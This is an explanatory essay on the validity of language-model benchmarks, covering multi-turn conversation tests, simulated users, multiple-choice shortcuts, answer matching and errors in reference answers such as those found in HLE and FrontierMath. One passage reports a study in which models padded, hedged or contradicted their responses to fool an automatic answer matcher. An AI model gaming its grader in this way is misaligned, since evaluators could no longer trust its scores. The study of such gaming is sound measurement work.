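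Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined "aptitude" as the 90th percentile of the scores for each instruction, and "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models often guessed the missing facts, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. A final message repeating all the facts raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored on the original instructions.

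The simulated user is unusually unhelpful at the start, and few people would reveal a school exercise one clause at a time. But in a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, splitting the information between just two messages still caused the problem.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, repeated the experiment with newer models and two further changes. The user could correct an earlier fact, or ask about a related task before switching to the one in the benchmark. Each change happened twice per conversation. These are the scores for GPT-5.5:

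| Conversation | GSM8K | Database queries | Web search | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Facts revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Facts corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing the facts gradually lowered GPT-5.5's GSM8K score by only 3 points, compared with 26 for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Newer models are probably better at this, but the second test was also easier because it split the facts among only three messages. Switching tasks caused more trouble in mathematics and database queries. When the simulated user restated all its current requirements at each turn, GPT-5.5's database score after a switch rose from 65% to 75%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from working out which earlier facts still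 applied.

The SWE-bench column is weak evidence because it covers only 50 tasks, so a four-point change is a difference of two tasks. Three other models scored zero there with all three changes. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, was reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so its zero doesn't measure how well it follows a conversation.

Rewording can also affect models that look up documents before answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with seven search methods on questions that require several facts. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the models received each question as a series of clues over a conversation instead of all at once. With some search methods, much of the loss came from rephrasing the question as clues, because the new wording retrieved worse documents. The search method that scored highest on complete questions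 lost the most points in the conversational format.

Long conversations also reveal faults that a one-turn test cannot. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) had six models revise code over eight turns as the requirements changed. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, a revision broke behaviour that had worked earlier.

Evidence from real follow-up questions is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average mark fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The later questions may be harder, and there is no single-message version to compare them with.

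### Taking facts out of a bug report

In the snowball experiments, the model eventually receives every fact. Developers often leave some out, so Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to match the requests in *SWE-chat*. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each description by the kind of information they held and rephrased them casually. The researchers then kept only the problem and, in about a quarter of cases, some miscellaneous details. The code to repair and the grading tests stayed the same.

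All seven models scored lower on the realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 points (6.4 on average). Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models, changing the style and the facts separately. Casual wording alone had no significant effect. For bug reports, removing reproduction steps, details of the user's system and miscellaneous information lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the description of what the program should do lowered them by another 8.0 points.

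Some of that loss may come from the grading. When a developer doesn't describe the desired behaviour, several repairs can be reasonable, but the tests still expect the original one. The agents also couldn't ask what the developer wanted. The 6.4 points therefore include both mistakes by the models and failures on requests that nobody could be sure of interpreting correctly.

The ranking changed slightly, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. It overtook two models that had been at most one point ahead, so the change is weak evidence that realistic prompts reorder models. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and one of the two, Qwen3.7 Plus, but their published scores imply a shift of only 1.5 points. The study also left out the strongest coding models of the time.

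### Can a model play the user?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many conversational benchmarks use a model as the user. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with models acting as patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people using the same assistants. They were also too uniform, choosing the right action either in all ten attempts or in none for 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were only slightly harder for people when choosing an action, and no harder when naming conditions.

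The customer service benchmark τ-bench shows a similar bias. It tests whether an agent can handle requests such as changing a flight, with a model playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead in 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People were less polite and gave less information at once. Of their messages, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer.

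Simulated users sometimes make a test harder. Four models trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, perhaps because the models were bad at following the task instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulated customer moved GPT-4o's success rate as an agent from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tested 18 tasks with real people. With Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

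The first of these differences is partly a selection effect. The researchers picked tasks that had failed five times in a row, and some would probably have succeeded on a sixth attempt with the same simulated customer. Selection is a weaker explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because that fall began near the middle of the scale.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A benchmark with one simulated customer would not measure this difference.

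### Tests made from real prompts

Another way to get realistic prompts is to take them from chat logs. *WildBench* (2024) did this after its makers found that an earlier test, AlpacaEval, had about 20 requests for recipes. They selected varied and difficult requests and reviewed each by hand. The wording is real, but the set isn't representative, because easy requests are a large part of what people ask. A high score on *WildBench* is therefore better evidence of how a model handles difficult requests than of how it handles typical ones.

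The logs are also selective. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to share their sessions and work on public code, so they may write differently from staff at a bank. Kim and colleagues then discarded most of the sessions for not opening with a suitable request. Logs also go out of date, as Chalkidis found when looking for prompts about a recent war.

Another problem with logged conversations is that the user was replying to a different model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for undesirable behaviour, such as flattery, by giving models part of a real conversation and having them write the next reply. The tested model can't affect what the user says next, so asking a good clarifying question gets it no extra information. Rankings from opening messages largely carried over to these longer conversations (a rank correlation of 0.73 for 15 models), with some large exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6,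 which fell from sixth to 14th.

Real requests rarely come with a reference answer, so somebody has to judge the responses. On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then ranks the models using these votes. The prompts are fresh, and voters have an advantage over outside graders because they know what they wanted. But the voters are volunteers, and many may be testing the models instead of seeking help. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer will also find it hard to notice a mistake stated confidently, and may vote for the more pleasant reply.

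### When a clean prompt is the right test

Defenders of ordinary benchmarks can reply that a clean prompt separates ability from communication. If a model fails after a vague request, the cause could be missing knowledge, a bad guess about what the user meant, or a user who left out the key fact. A complete prompt rules out the last two. The medical study depends on such prompts, because the models' 94.9% average on the full scenarios is the evidence that most of the failures with participants came from the exchange of information and not from a lack of medical knowledge.

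The reply is right for claims about what a model can do when it has the relevant facts. Such claims matter to a hospital whose software sends complete records to a model, or to an engineer who writes detailed specifications. Clean prompts are also reasonable for checking whether a new model knows more than an old one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) also distinguishes what a model can do from how it performs under particular conditions. METR found that agents' code often fell short of what project maintainers would accept, but didn't call this a basic limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

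When a test is used to support a claim that a chatbot can advise the public, communication is part of the ability being tested, as it is in Messick's example of "mathematical power". A good doctor, for instance, needs to ask patients about their symptoms as well as know about diseases.

Developers can measure both by running the same tasks with complete prompts, with incomplete prompts and with real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. The test with people doesn't have to be enormous. With 600 responses per group, as in the medical study, a success rate near 35% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 56% to 44%.

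## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among several wrong ones, which people rarely do when they ask a chatbot a question. Benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA use this format because a program can grade each answer just by comparing two letters. But a model can sometimes pick the right option even if it couldn't answer the question without the options.

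### Choosing and answering

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the difference between answering freely and choosing from a list. Most questions have a set A of many correct answers, if only because people can word the same answer in many ways. When a model answers freely, it succeeds if its response is in A. In a multiple-choice test, the model gets the question with one member of A and several wrong options, called distractors. It only has to separate the correct answer from those distractors.

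A solver that can reliably check answers can pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option in turn. But a solver can also pass without this ability, because picking the best of four options doesn't require recognising that a single answer is wrong. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) mixed in questions with no correct option. GPT-4o answered 89% of the ordinary questions correctly but recognised that every option was wrong in only 29% of the others. The test was small (150 questions of each kind) and its models are now old, but most benchmarks don't test this ability.

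The options can also give the answer away. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. Nine of the options are figures such as 2.3 J/K and −3.5 J/K, and the correct answer is the tenth, a plain 0. Someone who knows no thermodynamics might pick it as the odd one out.

### Options without the question

Chandak and colleagues tested how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, could learn to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions where these existed, and otherwise on half of the test, then scored it on questions not used in training. The last column of the table is (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance), the fraction of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score that the model closed.

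| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (common sense) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix this problem. The original TruthfulQA had several wrong options per question, and the right option was often the odd one out, so its makers cut the options to two. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag. Models scored up to 70% on HellaSwag when researchers asked them to choose an answer without the question. The cleaning lowered that score, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). Evidently, a trained model can use clues that prompting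 alone does not reveal.

Distractors written by a language model seem to make it easier to guess the answer from the options alone. If people wrote the right answer and a model wrote most of the wrong ones, they may differ in length, detail or style, and a classifier can learn the difference. Chandak and colleagues found that a classifier shown only the options scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. It would score 39% if it could reject all the distractors GPT-4-Turbo added and then did as well as on MMLU's original four options. The extra options may therefore have done little to stop this kind of guessing, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks don't have the same questions. On *YourBench*'s remake of MMLU, where a model wrote all the options, accuracy from the options alone was 61%.

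Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check answer options for common faults. The models flagged 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions for implausible distractors, compared with 7% of MMLU's, and 22% for having more than one correct option, compared with 10%. In one question, the answer is "zero", but one of the distractors, "does not change", means the same thing. Extra correct options lower scores, whereas implausible distractors raise them.

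### Does a model use the clues?

The classifier in these experiments was trained on many sets of options with the right one marked. A model taking the test in the usual way has had no such training, and it also sees the question. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that its score may therefore not depend on the clues at all.

Models can do well when they see only the options, even without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three models. Sometimes the models relied on superficial clues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements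 or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model picked the right option and 9% of cases where it didn't.

These explanations passed three checks for consistency, but they may not describe how the models really chose. If they are roughly accurate, choosing the right answer without seeing the question often takes knowledge. It still doesn't show that a model could answer the question without the answer choices, because the model worked out the question from a list that included the answer.

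*BenchMarker* uses a stricter definition, counting a shortcut only if models pick the right option and also guess the wrong question. This reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. If the models had relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have done better on the first group, so this is decent evidence that shortcuts added little to their scores. However, the questions with shortcuts may have been harder in other ways, and the automatic labels agreed with human ones only 82% of the time.

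Removing guessable questions may prevent guessing only by the model used to identify them. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this approach on 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and discarded the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, again without the question, Haiku scored 20.4%, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, while most weaker models scored near chance.

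The strong models were probably using legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", but only the first is a phrase from the civil code. Memorization is an unlikely explanation because, although the questions had been public since 2024, models that could reproduce a question's hidden distractor were no better at answering it blind.

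The form of the options matters too. Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, another set of law questions, because its options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without them.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest, it picks the right option with probability g. Then

score = q + (1 − q)g

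and therefore q = (score − g) / (1 − g).

A model that scores 70% on four-option questions can answer 60% of them without guessing if its guesses on the rest are random (g = 25%). If it guesses from the options as accurately as the classifier did on MMLU (g = 39%), it can answer only about 51% without guessing.

The second calculation assumes independence: the options help equally often whether or not the model could answer without them. The 39% is an average over all questions, but the formula needs the success rate on questions the model can't answer without the options. If the clues are mostly in easy questions, which the model could answer anyway, then g is below 39% and q is above 51%. Partial knowledge has the opposite effect. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, g is 50%, and a score of 70% would mean that it can answer only 40% of the questions without the options.

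The correction matters less at high scores, because fewer answers are guesses. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered Ukrainian questions with the question text and about 52% without it. Under the same assumption, it answered about 91% of them without guessing.

The random-guessing rate usually underestimates g. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Nearly every model gained more from seeing the options than random guessing would have added to its score without them. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, which guessing would raise to at most 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

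One innocent explanation, that the model makes a small slip and then picks the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap between the two formats may come from grading, because a program marked the free responses and may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

### The order of the options

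Models may also favour a particular letter or position in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter. One version of the Falcon model, which normally scored 51.5%, scored 38.3% when the answer was always A and 69.1% when it was always D. Llama-30B normally scored well below GPT-3.5-turbo but outscored it when the answer was always A.

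The letters caused much of this. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points. It fell to 1.0 when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, but only to 5.1 when they shuffled them so that, for example, D came first. Position matters more for some other models. In Ovcharov's test without questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose the first option, and replacing the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or numbers hardly changed that.

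Moving the right answer through all four positions separates a habit of picking certain positions from knowledge. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the answer in a given position is the rate at which it picks that position. Those rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy must be 25%, however strong the habit. Sonnet scored 12.2% with the answer in first place and 65.0% with it in last place, and averaged 35.7% across all four positions. The 10.7 points above 25% must come from the content of the options.

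Newer models are less sensitive to answer order, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment that moves every right answer to one letter. With no examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. It was 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4, but 1.5 when the model reasoned step by step. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points. Longer reasoning nearly removed the effect for an earlier DeepSeek model.

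A small gap can also mean that a test is too easy to reveal position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment with four models in which the bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

These experiments exaggerate the effect on ordinary scores, because most benchmarks spread the right answers over all the letters. Testers can remove most of the remaining effect by asking each four-option question four times, so that every option appears once under each letter, and averaging the results. This takes four times as much compute and doesn't prevent a model from guessing the answer from the content of the options.

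### Answer matching

Taking the options away removes the clues, but then somebody has to grade free responses. Answer matching gives this job to a second model:

1. The tester keeps only questions that make sense without the options and have a single correct answer, apart from differences in wording.
2. The model under test sees the question alone and writes a response.
3. The second model, called the matcher, receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer.
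4. The score is the share of responses that match.

A model that judges responses without a reference answer has a much harder task than the matcher, because it more or less needs to be able to solve the question, and the matcher doesn't.

Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods with a rule-based checker on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance like the kappa in Bean and colleagues' survey but also allows for how often the graders approve a response. When two graders agree on a share P of the responses, and m is the average share that they mark correct,

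π = (P − E) / (1 − E), where E = m² + (1 − m)²

E is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each approve half of the responses and agree on 90% of them, then E is 0.5 and π is 0.8.

| Grading method | Agreement with the checker (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, by the probability of each option's text | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
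| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion parameters that lacked the reference answer. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% and 52%), but it often gave credit for different questions, so many individual marks can be wrong even when the average is realistic.

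The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because the matcher and the checker graded the same response, while the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt at the problem. Models aren't perfectly consistent, so even two free-response attempts wouldn't agree perfectly, and 1.0 is too high a standard. But inconsistency alone should produce errors in both directions, whereas 85% of the multiple-choice errors gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer.

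### Checking matchers against people

No rule-based checker exists for most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each benchmark by hand. The responses came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The graders used web searches and calculators to compare each response with the reference answer. They also noted whether each question was clear without its options and had only one correct answer. They agreed that 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions met both conditions.

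On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without the reference answer did worse, mostly because they approved wrong responses, and multiple choice did even worse. These results show that matchers can compare answers as people do, but not that the reference answers are right, since the human graders relied on them too.

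Scores fell sharply without the answer options. On the suitable GPQA Diamond questions, models lost more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. Some rankings also changed. For example, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while Llama-4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond.

Matching cost no more than multiple choice for the 17 models tested, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher. Models write shorter responses when they don't see options, and the savings covered the cost of the matcher. When they do see options, they often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't on the list, try again or go through the options one by one.

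### Where matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. Some ask "Which of the following is correct?", and others leave it unclear how specific the answer should be. Filtering removed more than half of Chandak and colleagues' questions, with especially heavy losses in law, psychology and history. The remaining test therefore fixes one weakness of the benchmark but narrows its coverage. Answer matching is also unsuitable for translations, summaries and proofs, where good responses can differ greatly.

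A model might also write responses designed to fool the matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their responses, hedge when unsure, or follow the correct answer with a contradiction. Nearly all these tricks lowered scores. The results for hedging suggest that marking answers only right or wrong is safer than giving partial credit. Hedging on GPQA Diamond turned a wrong mark into a right one for at most 9.4% of questions under right-or-wrong marking. With partial credit, hedging raised the mark on 13% to 49% of questions, depending on the models and the type of question.

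The attacks were fairly weak, however. One question was how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen, and the correct answer is that they are one-ninth as long. The hedged response was only that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". Any competent matcher would reject this because it doesn't include the one-ninth figure. The researchers didn't test attacks that adapt to a particular matcher. They did find that the results depended on which matcher was used. Google's small Gemma-2-2B approved every response in some parts of the test.

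### When multiple choice is good enough

Multiple choice can still be useful for comparing models, even if its scores are too high. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of responses from six chatbots to the same news questions, with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without, but the chatbots ranked in the same order both ways. By the guessing formula, the chatbots got about 55% of the questions they couldn't answer without options right when they had them.

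The formula also shows why the models' ranking can stay the same. If g is the same for every model, a difference of d in what two models know becomes a difference of (1 − g)d in their scores. With g at 55%, a 10-point lead shrinks to 4.5 points but doesn't reverse. It can reverse if the model that knows less is much better at using the options, and Raman and colleagues found large differences in this ability.

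They also tested a procedure in which the model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must immediately reply with a letter. This keeps grading easy and removes much of the help the options give. The scores predicted free-response performance well. The procedure doesn't work for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again once they see the options.

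For some claims, help from the options isn't a flaw. A doctor who wants a model to choose between four possible diagnoses is setting a multiple-choice question. But such requests are a small part of ordinary use. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which they made up 7.2% of the tasks in shared ChatGPT conversations. Even for free-response claims, Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the matched score, because persuasive wording can't change which letter a model picked. A model that does well only when another model grades it may have learned to fool the grader.

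## How does grading against one reference answer distort scores?

When a benchmark question isn't multiple choice, a grader usually compares the model's written answer with a single reference answer. The grader may reject a correct response because its wording differs, the question has several good answers, or the reference answer is wrong. These false rejections lower the score. The grader may also accept a response that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which raises the score. If "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, a model scores highest by always guessing.

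### Correct answers in other words

NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, includes one about Beijing's previous name. "Jicheng" is correct, but exact match rejects it because it is missing from the reference answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happened. They gave 301 of the questions to 12 systems, and two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written each one. A third person settled their 202 disagreements.

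| System | Exact match | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² (searches Wikipedia) | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, tended to write long statements. Without examples, it ranked last of the 12 systems under exact match but tied for fourth under human graders. Showing it 64 questions with their answers raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its accuracy under human graders by only 4.4, so most of the exact-match gain came from learning the expected format. With examples, it overtook EMDR² for first place under human graders, though a lead of 2.7 points on 301 questions could easily be due to chance.

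About half of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected had the same meaning as a reference answer, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". Another 15% were more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a text-matching rule that rejects "September 8, 2010" because the reference answer is "8 September 2010".

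Automatic grading is closer to human grading when the reference answer is a pattern that allows for different wordings instead of a fixed phrase. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven of the systems on questions from a 2002 competition that used such patterns. Automatic scores averaged 9.9 points below human scores, compared with 24 points below for exact match on NQ-Open. The gap still hid progress, because a system from 2002 beat both versions of InstructGPT under the patterns, while human graders put InstructGPT up to 2.9 points ahead.

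Language models can recognise most rewordings, but early ones also accepted wrong answers. Many of InstructGPT's long answers contained invented details, and when it graded its own answers against the reference answers, it accepted 30 that the human graders had rejected, about 10% of the questions. GPT-4 accepted only nine of these, and the models used to compare answers with references in Chandak and colleagues' later study graded about as well as people.

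Mathematical answers are easier to compare because a program can check whether two expressions are equal, but the program can have faults too. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has models submit a short program that returns the answer. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI found its grader had mishandled one of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem, which is worth 2.1 percentage points.

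### Questions with several good answers

NQ-Open also includes a question about when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs. The answer could be 26 February 2018 or 7 May 2018, depending on when someone asks. Another question calls for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and "the United States Postal Service" is correct but isn't among the reference answers. Questions like this one, which have a list of correct answers, accounted for 20.6% of the false rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues found. *AmbigQA*, a 2020 study they cite, had already found that ambiguous questions were common in the benchmark.

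Better graders help less with list questions than with reworded answers. With GPT-4 as the grader, total false rejections fell by 72%, but those on list questions fell by half at most. Comparing meanings shows only that "Postal Service" differs from the stored example. To accept it as correct, the grader needs some of the knowledge that the reference answer was supposed to supply.

Storing more reference answers works if the list of good answers is short, but a request such as "suggest a name for my bakery" has no complete list. Grading against a single reference answer also doesn't measure variety and can even lower the score of a model that shows it. Suppose one model always names the Postal Service as its example of a monopoly, while another names five correct examples, including the Postal Service, equally often. If the Postal Service is the only reference answer, the first model scores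 100% and the second 20%, although neither ever makes a mistake. With all five examples stored, both score 100%, and the score doesn't show that the first model always gives the same answer. Measuring variety would require asking each question many times and counting the different good answers.

Many benchmark makers avoid the problem by leaving out open-ended requests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, excludes open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 article by its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and the consortium of people who contributed questions. This makes grading more reliable but narrows what the test covers.

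### Wrong reference answers

One HLE question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

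FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with its own agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

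In response, HLE's organisers ran their own review and reported in a revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They argued that this much disagreement is normal in expert-level benchmarks. That may be so, and a contradiction in the literature doesn't prove an answer wrong. But if experts disagree about the answer, it is hard to justify marking every other response wrong. The organisers' 2026 article still describes each solution as "unambiguous".

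HLE's selection method probably made errors more common. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models failed, and a model is nearly always marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter leaves 190 of those and all 50 faulty ones. This raises the error rate from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the questions. HLE's real filter was about this severe, reducing more than 70,000 attempts to about 13,000 submissions.

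Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited all of HLE in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside experts check each question and answer, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own reviewers. They judged 668 questions (27%) sound as released, repaired 1,143 (46%), and couldn't settle the remaining 689. A repair didn't always mean that the answer was wrong, since the faults included missing conditions and garbled notation.

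Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions produced the whole gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the test, which is close to the other two estimates. The revised scores may be slightly too high, because the audit used the models' disagreement with the reference answers to help find suspicious questions and was therefore more likely to miss errors that the models shared with those answers.

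FrontierMath had a similar problem, although more than 60 mathematicians helped to develop it and others reviewed every problem. At its launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch AI released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

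The estimate rose from 5% to 42% because the reviewers checked more thoroughly. Models had also become good enough at mathematics to help find the mistakes. Epoch AI had misstated one of FrontierMath's public problems, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. A low published error rate may therefore only mean that nobody has checked the problems carefully.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly similar. Wrong reference answers had therefore made models look weaker at mathematics than they were.

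### What a score near 100% can show

Even a few wrong reference answers matter once models get nearly everything right. Let e be the share of questions with wrong reference answers, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and b how often it gives the stored wrong answer on the others. Then

score = (1 − e)a + eb

A model that never makes a mistake has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, it scores 97%.

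Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on this test, and neither ever gives a stored wrong answer. Both are then marked wrong on the 3% of questions whose stored answers are wrong, so the first model fails about 1% of the sound questions and the second fails none. The one-point gap could be the difference between occasional mistakes and perfect reliability.

A third model that scores 99% must have matched the wrong reference answer on at least two-thirds of the faulty questions. It may have seen the answers in training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. Either way, the two extra points are a reason to distrust the score.

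A benchmark's exact error rate is usually unknown, which makes high scores even harder to interpret. GSM8K's error rate is estimated at under 2%, so a model that scores 98% could be solving every sound problem or failing one in 50 of them.

A faulty problem matters more on a small test. The revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, of which 41 are private. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on this tier in June 2026, which would be 36 of the 41. If the audit missed one faulty problem, that problem could account for one of the model's five failures.

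### Right answers from bad reasoning

A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a correct guess from a proof. For example, a question might ask for the largest number of regions that can be made inside a circle by joining every pair of five points on it with straight lines. With one, two, three and four points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model that simply continues the doubling would answer 16, which is correct. But the doubling rule is wrong, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

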